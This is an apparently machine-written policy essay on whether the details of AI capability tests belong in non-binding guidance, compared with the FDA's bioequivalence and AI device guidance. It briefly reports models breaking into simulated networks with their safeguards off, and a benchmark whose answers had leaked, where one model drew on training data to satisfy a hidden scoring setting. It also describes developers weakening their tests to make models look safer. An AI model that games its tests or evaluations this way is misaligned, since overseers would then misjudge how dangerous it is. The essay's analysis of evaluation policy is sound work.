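# Putting AI Test Details in Non-Binding Guidance

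## Statutes, regulations, guidance and the details of an AI test

A law can require a company to test an AI model without specifying what the test should contain. Someone else then has to choose the tasks, the number of tries and the result that counts as dangerous. Public bodies often set out these details in guidance documents, which explain how they read or will apply the law without creating new legal duties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has long worked this way. On its page *Guidances*, it tells firms that they may use a different method if it also satisfies the law. In AI, the European Union's AI Office and several government AI safety institutes now publish documents on testing that nobody is legally bound to follow. Officials can revise such a document without going back to the legislature, which matters when the models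 change every few months. But no court will enforce the document against a firm that ignores it, and a firm that follows it may still not know whether it has done enough.

### Three layers of rules

The top layer is the statute. In the United States, Congress passes statutes, and only Congress can change them. In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, adopt them. The EU calls some of its statutes "regulations", including the AI Act of 2024, so they are easy to confuse with the regulations in the next layer down.

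A regulation in the American sense is a rule with the force of law that an agency makes under powers granted by statute. (The nearest EU equivalents are the European Commission's delegated and implementing acts.) *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) sets out the procedure. The agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, respond to the major criticisms and publish a final text, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. "Significant" rules, those that have large economic effects or raise important policy questions, also go to a White House office for review, both as a proposal and as a final text, and wait 60 days before taking effect.

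Each review generally takes up to 90 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). The presidential order on these reviews recommends at least 60 days for comments. Two reviews, one comment period and the final wait come to about 300 days, not counting the months officials spend writing the proposal and working through the comments. An agency can skip the proposal if it has "good cause", such as an emergency, and a minor rule moves faster. But to amend a regulation, an agency ordinarily goes through notice and comment again.

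Guidance ranks below statutes and regulations, and an agency can write it alone. *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) says that agencies can issue and revoke guidance more quickly than regulations, with fewer resources and less public involvement. However, agencies may use guidance only to explain existing duties, not to add new ones.

A firm that disregards a statute or a valid regulation has broken the law, and the agency can seek the penalties the statute provides. The firm can challenge a regulation in court, and the court may set it aside if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped the required procedure or acted arbitrarily. Disregarding guidance is not, on the face of it, unlawful. To punish a firm for doing so, the agency has to show that the firm breached the statute or a regulation, and the guidance can at most explain why the agency sees a breach.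 Many firms still follow guidance because departing from it looks too risky.

### Four documents that go by the name of soft law

Lawyers use "soft law" for published norms that have no legal force of their own. The term covers texts with very different authors.

An agency that issues its own guidance will also decide later whether to bring a case, so a firm that reads the guidance learns something about its enforcer, whatever a court might think of the text.

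A code of practice applies to the companies that sign it. The main example in this field is the EU's code for general-purpose AI (models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots), which independent experts drafted. A company that signs commits to following the code and can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign must still meet all the Act's requirements and show compliance another way.

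Expert committees at bodies such as ISO and IEC write technical standards, working towards consensus. Many of the experts come from industry. A standard is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. In the EU, authorities presume that a product meeting a "harmonised" standard complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

The remaining kind is the best-practice paper from a research institute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses CAISSI, the government's institute for testing advanced AI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI. In January 2026 NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests, which software can score. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate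 AI. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the EU, published its own *Best Practice* (2026) paper, which builds on the NIST draft. On 24 November NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the help that a system gives a person with a task.

Such institutes can rarely act against a firm that ignores them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Almost every evaluation body it identified lacked the power to act on its own results.

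An institute's advice may end up in a standard, and a law may later refer to that standard. For example, NIST has been preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, a first text for standards bodies to work from, and intends it to fit with existing and future ISO/IEC standards.

### What a test specification contains

The International Network's paper defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures in a test, including which items evaluators use and how they word the prompts, query the model and score its outputs. A regulator also needs a statement of what the test measures and a result that triggers some consequence. The protocol and these two additions make up the test specification.

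The test in the table is invented. It is meant to show whether a model could help with cyberattacks, so it is bad news for the company if the model succeeds. The networks in the test are cyber ranges, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as simulated networks whose weaknesses experts have arranged into a chain of attack steps. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and a token limit caps how much work the model can do.

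| Part | Setting in the invented test | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Whether the model can break into a company network with no human help | Still sound |
| Task set | Five simulated company networks, each with one file to steal | Probably too easy |
| Number of attempts | Ten per network | Still sound, unless costs change |
| Tools and limits | A command line and common hacking programs, no internet, 10 million tokens per attempt | Tools and token limit out of date |
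| Elicitation (the work of getting the model to show what it can really do) | Refusals switched off; two weeks of tuning prompts on separate practice networks | Method sound, prompts out of date |
| Scoring | Share of attempts in which the model steals the file | Still sound |
| Pass mark | Extra safeguards if the model succeeds in more than one attempt in ten on any network | Out of date along with the tasks |

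Small choices in the lower rows can decide the outcome. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of stealing the file in each attempt on one of the networks, and the attempts are independent, then over ten attempts it will steal the file at least once about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and more than once about 26 percent of the time. A regulator who writes "at least once" into the pass mark instead of "more than once" will therefore flag this model on that network more than twice as often.

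Real test results also depend on how the test is scored. In April 2026 AISI reported results from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It therefore scores 30 percent if only complete attacks count and 69 percent if steps count. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. It would have passed if only complete attacks counted, but would have been flagged under a threshold of half the steps on average.

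The task set goes out of date faster than any other detail of a test. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into the hardest of these ranges in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had not succeeded once. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). If an agency had begun writing The Last Ones into a regulation in April, the rule might still not have taken effect by December, and it would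 have specified a test that was much too easy for the best models.

Evaluators call a test saturated when it no longer separates the strongest models from one another. This is a smaller problem for a regulator than for someone ranking models, because a model that solves every task has still crossed the regulator's threshold. But once every new model crosses it, the regulator can no longer use the test to identify which ones need the strictest safeguards.

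Test designers can keep a test useful for longer by making it hard for current models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) cites advice from the benchmark designer Ofir Press that the best models should score between 0.1 and 10 percent on a new test, and that a test on which they start at 80 percent is already obsolete. The security firm Irregular leaves such room for improvement in its cyber tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the "Easy" challenges rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved a challenge in the "Elite" group.

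Limits on effort also become outdated. A limit that looked generous when officials wrote it down can later hide what a model is able to do. AISI tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security, in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months. At the newer rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older one. The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but some runs on The Last Ones used up to forty times that, or 100 million.

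Prompts have a similar problem, since wording that works well for one model may work poorly for its successor. The reasons for running several attempts and for keeping practice tasks separate from scored ones are statistical and do not depend on the model.

The pass mark could go in either binding rules or guidance, depending on how it is written. A number tied to five named networks is no longer useful once the test stops using those networks. OpenAI instead uses a description for its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A description like that still applies when the test tasks change, but someone has to judge whether a given set of scores meets it. OpenAI's preliminary conclusion about Astra was only that it could not rule out that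 the model had reached the Critical level.

### Where to write the rest

A statute whose only instruction is "evaluate the model" leaves every row of the table open. Article 55 of the AI Act goes little further, requiring standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. El Filali and Bedar point out that the companies themselves have to fill in the details. A legislature that dislikes that result could write the details into the statute and amend it whenever the tests become outdated. It could have an agency make a regulation, which would take most of a year for each significant change. Or it could leave the details to guidance, a code, a standard or an institute's paper, which people can revise without changing the law but which are not binding by themselves.

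How detailed a text is and how binding it is are separate matters. A text can be detailed but optional, as when the International Network's paper suggests that evaluators set aside two to five items for exploration, then use 70 to 80 percent of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. A bare duty to evaluate is compulsory but leaves the details open. Some rules are both detailed and compulsory. Under the AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

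In practice, the more detailed documents tend not to be the binding ones. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, observe that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than binding legislation does, yet carry no penalty for a firm that ignores it. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern. Only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and the definitions are concentrated in guidance and strategy documents. Their sample excludes the United States and China, and a count of definitions indicates only roughly how detailed a test is. Outside the EU, they found no jurisdiction that places a binding duty to evaluate on model developers, so in most of the jurisdictions they studied there is not yet a legal duty for guidance to explain.

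## How the FDA keeps test details in guidance

For decades, American drug and device companies have had a legal duty to test their products, and the FDA explains how to meet it in thousands of guidance documents. Congress and the agency have also made binding rules about the guidance, including who may comment on it, what words it may contain and when staff may depart from it.

### From a petition to a regulation

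The rules began with a complaint from industry. In May 1995, the Indiana Medical Device Manufacturers Council petitioned the FDA for written procedures that would give the public a meaningful part in its guidance process, according to *In Brief*, an item in the Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter on medical devices. The FDA proposed reforms in March 1996, held a public meeting that April, and published its first "good guidance practices" in *The Food and Drug Administration's Development, Issuance, and Use of Guidance Documents* (1997).

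Some commenters wanted guidance to bind the FDA, so that it could not demand more than a guidance document specified. The agency refused, replying that only statutes and regulations are binding and that a 1987 appeals court decision had cast doubt on guidance meant to constrain the agency itself. But it accepted that companies that follow guidance want some assurance that the FDA will generally find them in compliance. It therefore barred its staff from deviating from guidance without a good reason and a supervisor's agreement.

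Congress wrote this compromise into law in November 1997. The provision, now in the U.S. Code under *Regulations and hearings*, requires the FDA to develop guidance with public participation, mark it as non-binding, review it periodically and give people a way to complain if staff misuse it. Congress also told the FDA to set out the details in a regulation by 1 July 2000, but the agency didn't publish it until 19 September. The FDA had to take that regulation through notice and comment, but it can now issue each guidance document under the regulation's simpler procedure.

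### Writing guidance and departing from it

*Good guidance practices* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sorts guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers first interpretations of a statute or regulation, policy changes that are more than minor, complex scientific issues, and highly controversial issues. Level 2 covers everything else, which effectively means existing practices and minor changes.

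For a Level 1 document, the FDA normally announces a draft in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), posts the text and invites comments. It may also hold a public meeting or take the draft to an advisory committee. After reviewing the comments, it publishes a final version or a second draft. If prior comment is "not feasible or appropriate", the FDA can skip the draft stage, apply the document at once and take comments afterwards. It handles every Level 2 document the same way.

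The level depends on the change, not on the importance of the document. In the explanation it published with the regulation, *Administrative Practices and Procedures; Good Guidance Practices* (2000), the FDA noted that a very minor revision to a highly significant document would go through as Level 2. If an AI regulator copied the scheme, it could probably raise the token limit in a cyber test as a Level 2 change. A new set of tasks with a new pass mark would look more like Level 1.

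Every guidance document must state prominently that it is not binding. It may use words such as "must" or "required" only to describe a duty that a statute or regulation already imposes. Staff may not bypass the guidance procedure by announcing new expectations to the industry in a speech or an article.

A company may use a method other than the one in the guidance, and the FDA offers to discuss it. Several commenters in 2000 thought this discussion was required, but the FDA answered that a company doesn't have to discuss its approach with the agency beforehand. Companies therefore don't need permission to depart from guidance, but FDA employees need a supervisor's agreement. It is unclear from the regulation whether a reviewer who accepts a company's alternative is "departing" from guidance. If so, the rule that protects companies from unexpected demands also makes it a little harder for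 reviewers to approve something new.

A company that thinks a reviewer is treating guidance as binding can complain to the reviewer's supervisor, then to the next supervisor up, and to an ombudsman. The FDA says it will explain why its staff departed from a guidance document if asked, but it does not promise written reasons.

Two commenters asked for a safe harbour, a legal promise that following the guidance would protect a company from enforcement. Under their proposal, the FDA would have had to amend a guidance document, or at least propose to, before acting against a company that had followed it. Failing that, they wanted a company's use of the guidance to count as evidence that it had meant to comply with the regulations. The FDA turned them down because a promise not to act would bind the agency, which the 1997 statute does not allow. It did agree that inspectors may not list a failure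 to follow guidance among their findings.

In the same document, the FDA told companies that they "should not rely on any guidance document, draft or final". That is hard to reconcile with the assurance it had wanted to give them three years earlier. The most natural reading is that a company can expect consistent treatment from FDA staff but has no right to it. How far a company can rely on that expectation depends on the agency's habits, which are easiest to see in a test it has run for a long time.

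### The generic drug test, layer by layer

A company that wants to sell a generic drug files an abbreviated new drug application (ANDA) instead of repeating the original drug's clinical trials. It generally has to show, among other things, that its product is bioequivalent to the original, which for most drugs means that it delivers the active ingredient into the bloodstream in much the same way.

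The statute and the regulation both define bioequivalence in words, without a number. Under the statute, a generic is bioequivalent if the rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference" from those of the original at the same dose and under similar conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) similarly defines bioequivalence as the absence of a significant difference in the rate and extent to which the ingredient becomes available where the drug acts.

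The FDA puts the numerical limits for bioequivalence in guidance. In its draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the FDA says the regulation provides the definitions, the submission requirements and the acceptable types of study, and then recommends how to meet them. It recommends that the company calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages, and says the whole interval should usually fall between 80 and 125 percent. (These limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.) The FDA says it bases them on "a clinical judgment" that products outside the limits should not reach the market.

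Another FDA guidance document, *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), describes how to run the study and makes the pass mark more exact. It recommends that companies round the ends of the interval to two decimal places, so that 80.00 passes and 79.99 fails.

| Layer | What it holds for a typical generic pill | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
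| Statute | No significant difference in the rate and extent of absorption | Congress |
| Regulation | Types of study the FDA accepts; which product to compare with in human studies; duties to submit failed studies and keep samples for five years | The FDA, ordinarily through notice and comment |
| General guidance | Study design, blood sampling, meals, statistical method, 80.00 to 125.00 percent limits | The FDA, under its good guidance practices |
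| Product-specific guidance | Recommended studies for one particular drug | The FDA, under its good guidance practices |

In its general guidance, the FDA recommends 12 to 18 blood samples per person per dose for most drugs, and a gap of more than five half-lives between doses so that the first has cleared before the second. A half-life is the time the body takes to eliminate half the drug. When volunteers take the drug with food, they should usually eat the kind of meal that affects the gut most, with 900 to 1,000 kilocalories, about half of them from fat. The FDA's sample menu is two eggs fried in butter, two strips of bacon, two slices of buttered toast, hash browns and whole milk, and it allows beef or chicken instead of the bacon. The guidance also includes a rule for discarding data from volunteers who vomit. These settings correspond to the prompts, tools and token limits in an AI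 test. They are too detailed for Congress to vote on, but two laboratories that chose them differently might get different results for the same pill.

### Two invented products

Suppose 24 healthy volunteers each take a generic drug and the original on separate occasions, in random order. A laboratory measures each person's total exposure to the drug (the area under the curve of blood concentration over time) and peak blood concentration. The generic has to pass on both measures, but the calculation below covers only total exposure.

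The statistician works with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. For a simple balanced study of this kind, the interval is

ln(ratio) ± t × s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of volunteers, s is the typical variation within one person from dose to dose (as a standard deviation on the log scale), and t is a statistical constant, which is 1.717 for 24 volunteers.

Product A's average exposure is 95 percent of the original's, and s is 0.20. The margin is 1.717 × 0.20 × √(2/24) = 0.099. Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from 86.0 to 104.9 percent, so Product A passes.

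Product B also averages 95 percent of the original, but s is 0.50, so the margin grows to 0.248 and the interval runs from 74.1 to 121.7 percent. Product B fails because the study cannot rule out a true ratio below 80 percent. The method limits the chance of approving a product that truly lies outside the limits to about 5 percent, but some good products fail in small or noisy studies. The company could recruit more people, and 48 volunteers would be just enough if the measured ratio and variation stayed the same.

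The guidance offers another method for drugs like Product B. The FDA calls a drug highly variable if the measurements differ by 30 percent or more within the same person, which corresponds to an s of about 0.294. Patients on such a drug already have large swings from one dose of the original to the next, so there is a case for allowing a larger difference between the original and the generic. The company gives volunteers the original at least twice to measure how much it varies, and the permitted difference widens in proportion.

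In the FDA draft, the company calculates a 95 percent upper confidence bound for

(difference between the average logs)² − 0.797 × (s for the original)²

and passes if the bound is zero or less. The constant is (ln 1.25 ÷ 0.25)². The measured ratio must also still lie between 80 and 125 percent, so a company cannot use the wider limits to win approval for a product that looks far off on average.

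Suppose the 24 volunteers now take Product B twice and the original twice, and that both products vary by the same 0.50. The extra doses narrow the ordinary interval to 79.7 to 113.2 percent, which still fails. Under the scaled method, a standard approximation puts the bound at about −0.12, and Product B passes. At this level of variation, the scaled limits are equivalent to 64 and 156 percent.

The FDA has also used guidance to make the test stricter. Under the draft, a generic version of a drug for which a small change in dose can cause serious harm should pass both a scaled test and the ordinary 80 to 125 percent test, and its variability should be comparable with the original's. The statute uses the same words, "significant difference", for all these drugs. The FDA has used a non-binding document to decide how much a generic may differ from the original, which is an important question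 for patients.

The ban on mandatory wording makes pass marks awkward to write about, because it is difficult to describe a pass mark clearly and also call it a suggestion. In the 2022 draft on tests for skin products, the FDA wrote that two statistical conditions "must be satisfied", although both come from the guidance and not from the statute or the regulation.

Companies can still propose another method by writing to the FDA or asking for a meeting before they start a study that departs from the guidance. For one group of alternatives, studies whose design changes as data come in, the FDA says it would be persuaded by published work or simulations showing that the chance of passing a product that is not equivalent stays at 5 percent. This gives companies a more definite target than simply telling them to satisfy the law, which requires only that there be no significant difference.

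The FDA has revised the method several times without a change to the statutory definition. It recommended the 90 percent interval in 1992. In 2001 it added two more approaches, one of which it no longer uses. According to the notice announcing *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence; Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2026), the final version of the 2022 draft replaced the 2001 text on 29 May 2026, with new material on outliers, sample sizes and the scaled methods. The usual limits of 80 and 125 percent have not changed during this time.

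### The FDA's guidance on AI

The FDA deals with AI when it is part of a medical device or when a company uses it to produce evidence about a drug. Its main guidance on these uses contains much less test detail than the bioequivalence documents.

The most settled of the AI documents covers devices whose makers want to keep improving the model. Ordinarily, a significant change to a device already on the market can require a new submission to the FDA. A company can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original submission, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, as Fox reported in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*.

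The FDA published its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as a draft in April 2023 and in final form on 4 December 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. The FDA issued the current version on 18 August 2025. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) calls the December 2024 version "initial", but it was already final.

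The guidance asks the company to describe each planned change, the data and methods it will use to retrain and test the model, the results the new version has to achieve, and the risks. The company sets the numbers. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours on chest scans might propose to retrain it every year. It would release the new version only if that version found at least as many tumours as the old one on a fixed set of 1,000 scans, with no drop of more than one percentage point for any brand of scanner. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company has to stay within it to keep the benefit. The non-binding guidance thus leads to a test with legal consequences, but only for one product and only because the FDA has examined the plan.

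The second document is a draft on AI-enabled device software, which the FDA published in January 2025. It is 67 pages long (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*) and covers the whole life of a device, from design to monitoring after sale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, lists what a submission should contain, including a description of the device, evidence of its performance and a plan for managing risks. On testing, the draft deals mainly with the quality of the evidence, such as keeping test data separate from development data and checking performance in different groups of patients. It has no general equivalent of the 80 to 125 percent limits, which is understandable because it covers devices as different as heart monitors and scan readers.

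The FDA does not appear to have finalised this draft by early December 2026. In February, its device centre's list of planned guidance had the final version on the lower-priority "B-list", and such lists do not oblige the agency to issue anything.

The third document covers AI that companies use to produce evidence on the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The FDA published it as a draft in January 2025, titled *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It too seems to have remained a draft, and Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as one in February 2026. It proposes a seven-step process for establishing whether an AI model's output is credible enough for a specific "context of use", as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains.

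Suppose a company wants to use a model to decide which volunteers in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which should stay under observation. In the first two steps, the company states the question and the model's exact role in answering it. In the third, it assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model's output and how bad a wrong decision would be. The risk is high if the model alone decides who goes home and the drug's side effects can kill. It is lower if a doctor also examines every volunteer, because the decision then relies less on the model. The company then writes a plan for testing the model, carries it out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

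The company chooses the measures and pass mark for its own model, and the framework helps it decide how demanding they should be. The draft also encourages companies to approach the FDA early and covers how to maintain a model whose performance may change over time. Unlike the invented cyber test in the previous section, the framework leaves most of the table's rows empty, but it gives a method for filling them in.

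All three documents fall under the same procedure as the bioequivalence guidance, so their legal form does not explain the difference in detail. The FDA has had since 1992 to refine its answer to one statistical question about generic drugs. Its AI guidance covers products with many different uses, and for now the agency prefers to review each company's test individually.

### What an AI regulator may not have

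The FDA must approve a generic drug before it can go on sale. A company may run a different study from the one the guidance recommends, but it has to persuade a reviewer before it earns any money from the product. The regulation requires applicants to submit all their bioequivalence studies of the same formulation, including those that failed, so the reviewer also sees results the company might have chosen to leave out. The company eventually learns from the FDA's decision whether its evidence was good enough, even where the guidance was unclear.

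Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly release them without a regulator's prior approval. Even the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on these developers, does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. A company can therefore choose an alternative method and get no feedback on it until officials ask questions or something goes wrong. The right to use an alternative is more useful to the company, and safer for everyone else, when someone has to assess the method it chose.

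A generic company bears the burden of proof and can fail because its study is too noisy, as Product B did, so it has a good reason to run a careful one. A developer testing whether its model is dangerous often has the opposite incentive, because fewer attempts, weaker prompts and a lower token limit all make the model look safer. Vague guidance would therefore do more harm in AI testing than it does in generic drugs.

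An AI regulator could borrow the form of the FDA's test and ask the developer to show that the model's success rate is below a limit. If a model fails all ten independent attempts to steal the file in the invented cyber test, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 26 percent. Showing that it is below 10 percent would take 29 failures in a row. Repeating a badly prompted test 29 times proves little, so the regulator would still have to specify the elicitation or check it.

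Checking takes people who understand the tests. By 8 March 2026 the FDA had 2,407 product-specific guidances for generic drugs, and 61 percent of them recommended designs for studies of drug levels in the body. Agency staff had to work out each of those recommendations, and they also have to judge the alternatives that companies propose. Even the FDA has had limited resources for this work, which it cited in 2000 when it declined to promise new guidance within any fixed time. It also said it would not answer every comment, because doing so would slow the work down. The public bodies that now write about AI tests are far younger and smaller, and their subject changes faster.

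It has also helped that generic drug companies file one application after another, often with the same office, so each side has had many chances to learn what the other will accept. A company that misleads a reviewer this year will probably need the agency's trust next year. AI regulators might gain this advantage sooner than the others, since only a few companies build the most advanced models and they release new ones every few months.

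The question Congress gave the FDA about generic drugs is also unusually convenient, because there is an approved product to compare with and the comparison means the same thing today as it did in 1992. A regulator asking whether an AI model is too dangerous has no approved model for the new one to match, and its test tasks go out of date within a year. The closest parallel in the FDA's work is its review of AI-enabled devices that change after approval. The agency has not published a pass mark for these devices. Each company proposes its own, and the FDA examines the proposal before the product goes on sale, so the agency depends even more on its power of approval than it does with generic drugs.

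## The case for flexibility, premise by premise

The argument for putting test details in guidance has four premises:

1. A legislature can impose a duty to test and leave the details of the test to someone else.
2. Those details go out of date faster than anyone can amend a statute or a regulation.
3. Public bodies do in fact revise guidance faster than that.
4. The revisions make the tests better.

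The argument depends on all four premises. If the details contain decisions that belong to legislators, officials should not make those decisions in guidance. If officials revise guidance as slowly as regulations, the public gives up legal force and gains little. There is strong evidence that AI tests quickly lose their usefulness, but much weaker evidence that agencies keep their guidance up to date.

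### Details that are really decisions about risk

Most settings in the invented cyber test are easy to separate from the duty to test. A legislator who wants to know whether a model can break into a company network has no reason to care whether the token limit is 10 million or 20 million, as long as it is high enough to show what the model can do.

The pass mark is harder. In 2008, after signs that some drugs for type 2 diabetes might cause heart attacks, the FDA issued guidance on how to test new ones. It recommended that companies count heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients who did and did not take the drug, and calculate the ratio of the two groups' risks. A ratio of 1.0 means no difference, and 1.3 means 30 percent more events. The FDA recommended that, before applying for approval, a company should show that the top of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval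 was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally need another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3, and a 2007 statute allowed the FDA to order that trial.

Congress enacted neither number. In July 2008, most members of an FDA advisory committee thought a limit between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable, according to a background paper the FDA (2018) prepared for its review of the guidance ten years later. Suppose 100,000 patients take a drug, and 2,000 of them would have had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death that year anyway. A true ratio of 1.2 would mean 400 more such events, and a ratio of 1.4 would mean 800 more. No statistical method can determine how many extra events are acceptable in return for better control of blood sugar.

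The limit also determines how large a trial the company has to pay for. If the drug is in fact harmless and the company wants a 90 percent chance of passing, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly this many events:

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln R)²

Here R is the limit, 1.96 comes from the 95 percent interval and 1.28 from the 90 percent chance of passing. The formula gives about 1,260 events for a limit of 1.2, 610 for 1.3, 370 for 1.4 and 122 for 1.8. Choosing 1.2 instead of 1.4 would have more than tripled the size of the trial. The company that tested semaglutide against the 1.8 limit before approval planned its trial around at least 122 events.

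The FDA's officials were therefore deciding how much harm patients might have to bear and how much companies should spend to rule it out. There is a reasonable case for letting them decide, since they had consulted experts at a public meeting and Congress would probably gain little from debating 1.2 against 1.4. But it was still a decision about acceptable risk, and the FDA made it in a document whose contents it called non-binding recommendations.

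Thresholds that decide who is regulated raise the same difficulty. The EU wrote its computing threshold for models with systemic risk into the AI Act itself, so new guidance alone can't change which companies carry the extra duties.

One way to sort these cases is by what changes when the number does. Raising a token limit gives a more accurate measurement of the same model. Raising the diabetes limit from 1.3 to 1.4 tolerates more harm without improving the measurement. This distinction is fairly clear for diabetes drugs because the trials count the harm itself, but it is less clear for AI tests, which usually measure a proxy for harm. If officials replace five easy networks with five hard ones and keep the same pass mark, they raise the level of ability at which the extra safeguards begin.

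A legislature that wants to keep the decision about risk could describe what a model must not be able to do in the real world and leave the choice of networks to guidance. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold has roughly this form. One part of it covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" given only a general goal. Legislators could vote on a sentence like that, but officials would still make part of the decision about risk when they decided which networks count as hardened.

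### How quickly AI tests wear out

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems selected from 1,699 after three experts reviewed each one. Companies used it widely to report progress in programming. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised others to stop too.

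One reason was that the answers had leaked. The problems came from public code, which developers use to train their models. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the scoring software required a setting that the problem did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the program's release notes during training.

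The other reason was that many of the problems were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems. Some accepted only solutions that used a function name the model had not been given. A model that solved all the other problems on the test would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left almost no room to measure further improvement. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

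The leaks got worse as developers trained new models, but the faults had been in the test since 2024, and three expert reviews of each problem did not catch them. If a rule had named this test, a regulator would have had to amend it to deal with either problem, and an amendment for faults is as hard to schedule as one for leaks.

The UK's cyber ranges became too easy because the models improved. Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 later became the second model to do so, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That network had no active defences, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find. AISI deliberately planted no route in Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in all their completed runs reported in December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6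 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose security design had been reviewed.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The safeguards were off, so these results overstate what an ordinary user could do. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended, and nobody was defending the network. A corrected version with defenders might last longer.

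Suppose an agency spent five months building a range like this and then about ten months taking it through the rulemaking steps for a significant regulation. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about ninefold in those fifteen months. Newer models have already outpaced that estimate, according to Help Net Security.

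An agency could instead write an extremely hard test into a regulation, but it would also need easier tests, which it would have to keep replacing. Irregular does have hard tests that will last for years, or at least months. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 smallest tasks at least once, but Irregular's "Elite" challenges remain unsolved. However, a test that every model fails gives no warning that one is getting close to passing, which is why the agency would need the easier tests.

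### How quickly the FDA revises guidance

In March 2015, the FDA told the US Senate that turning draft guidance into final guidance took an average of 710 days at its drug centre, 743 at its biologics centre and 797 at its device centre, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA defends guidance timekeeping but admits one document took 15 years* (2015). OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified about 550 days after the test was published. If the FDA had published draft guidance recommending the test on the day it came out, and finalised it at its drug centre's average pace, the final version would have appeared about five months after OpenAI gave the test up.

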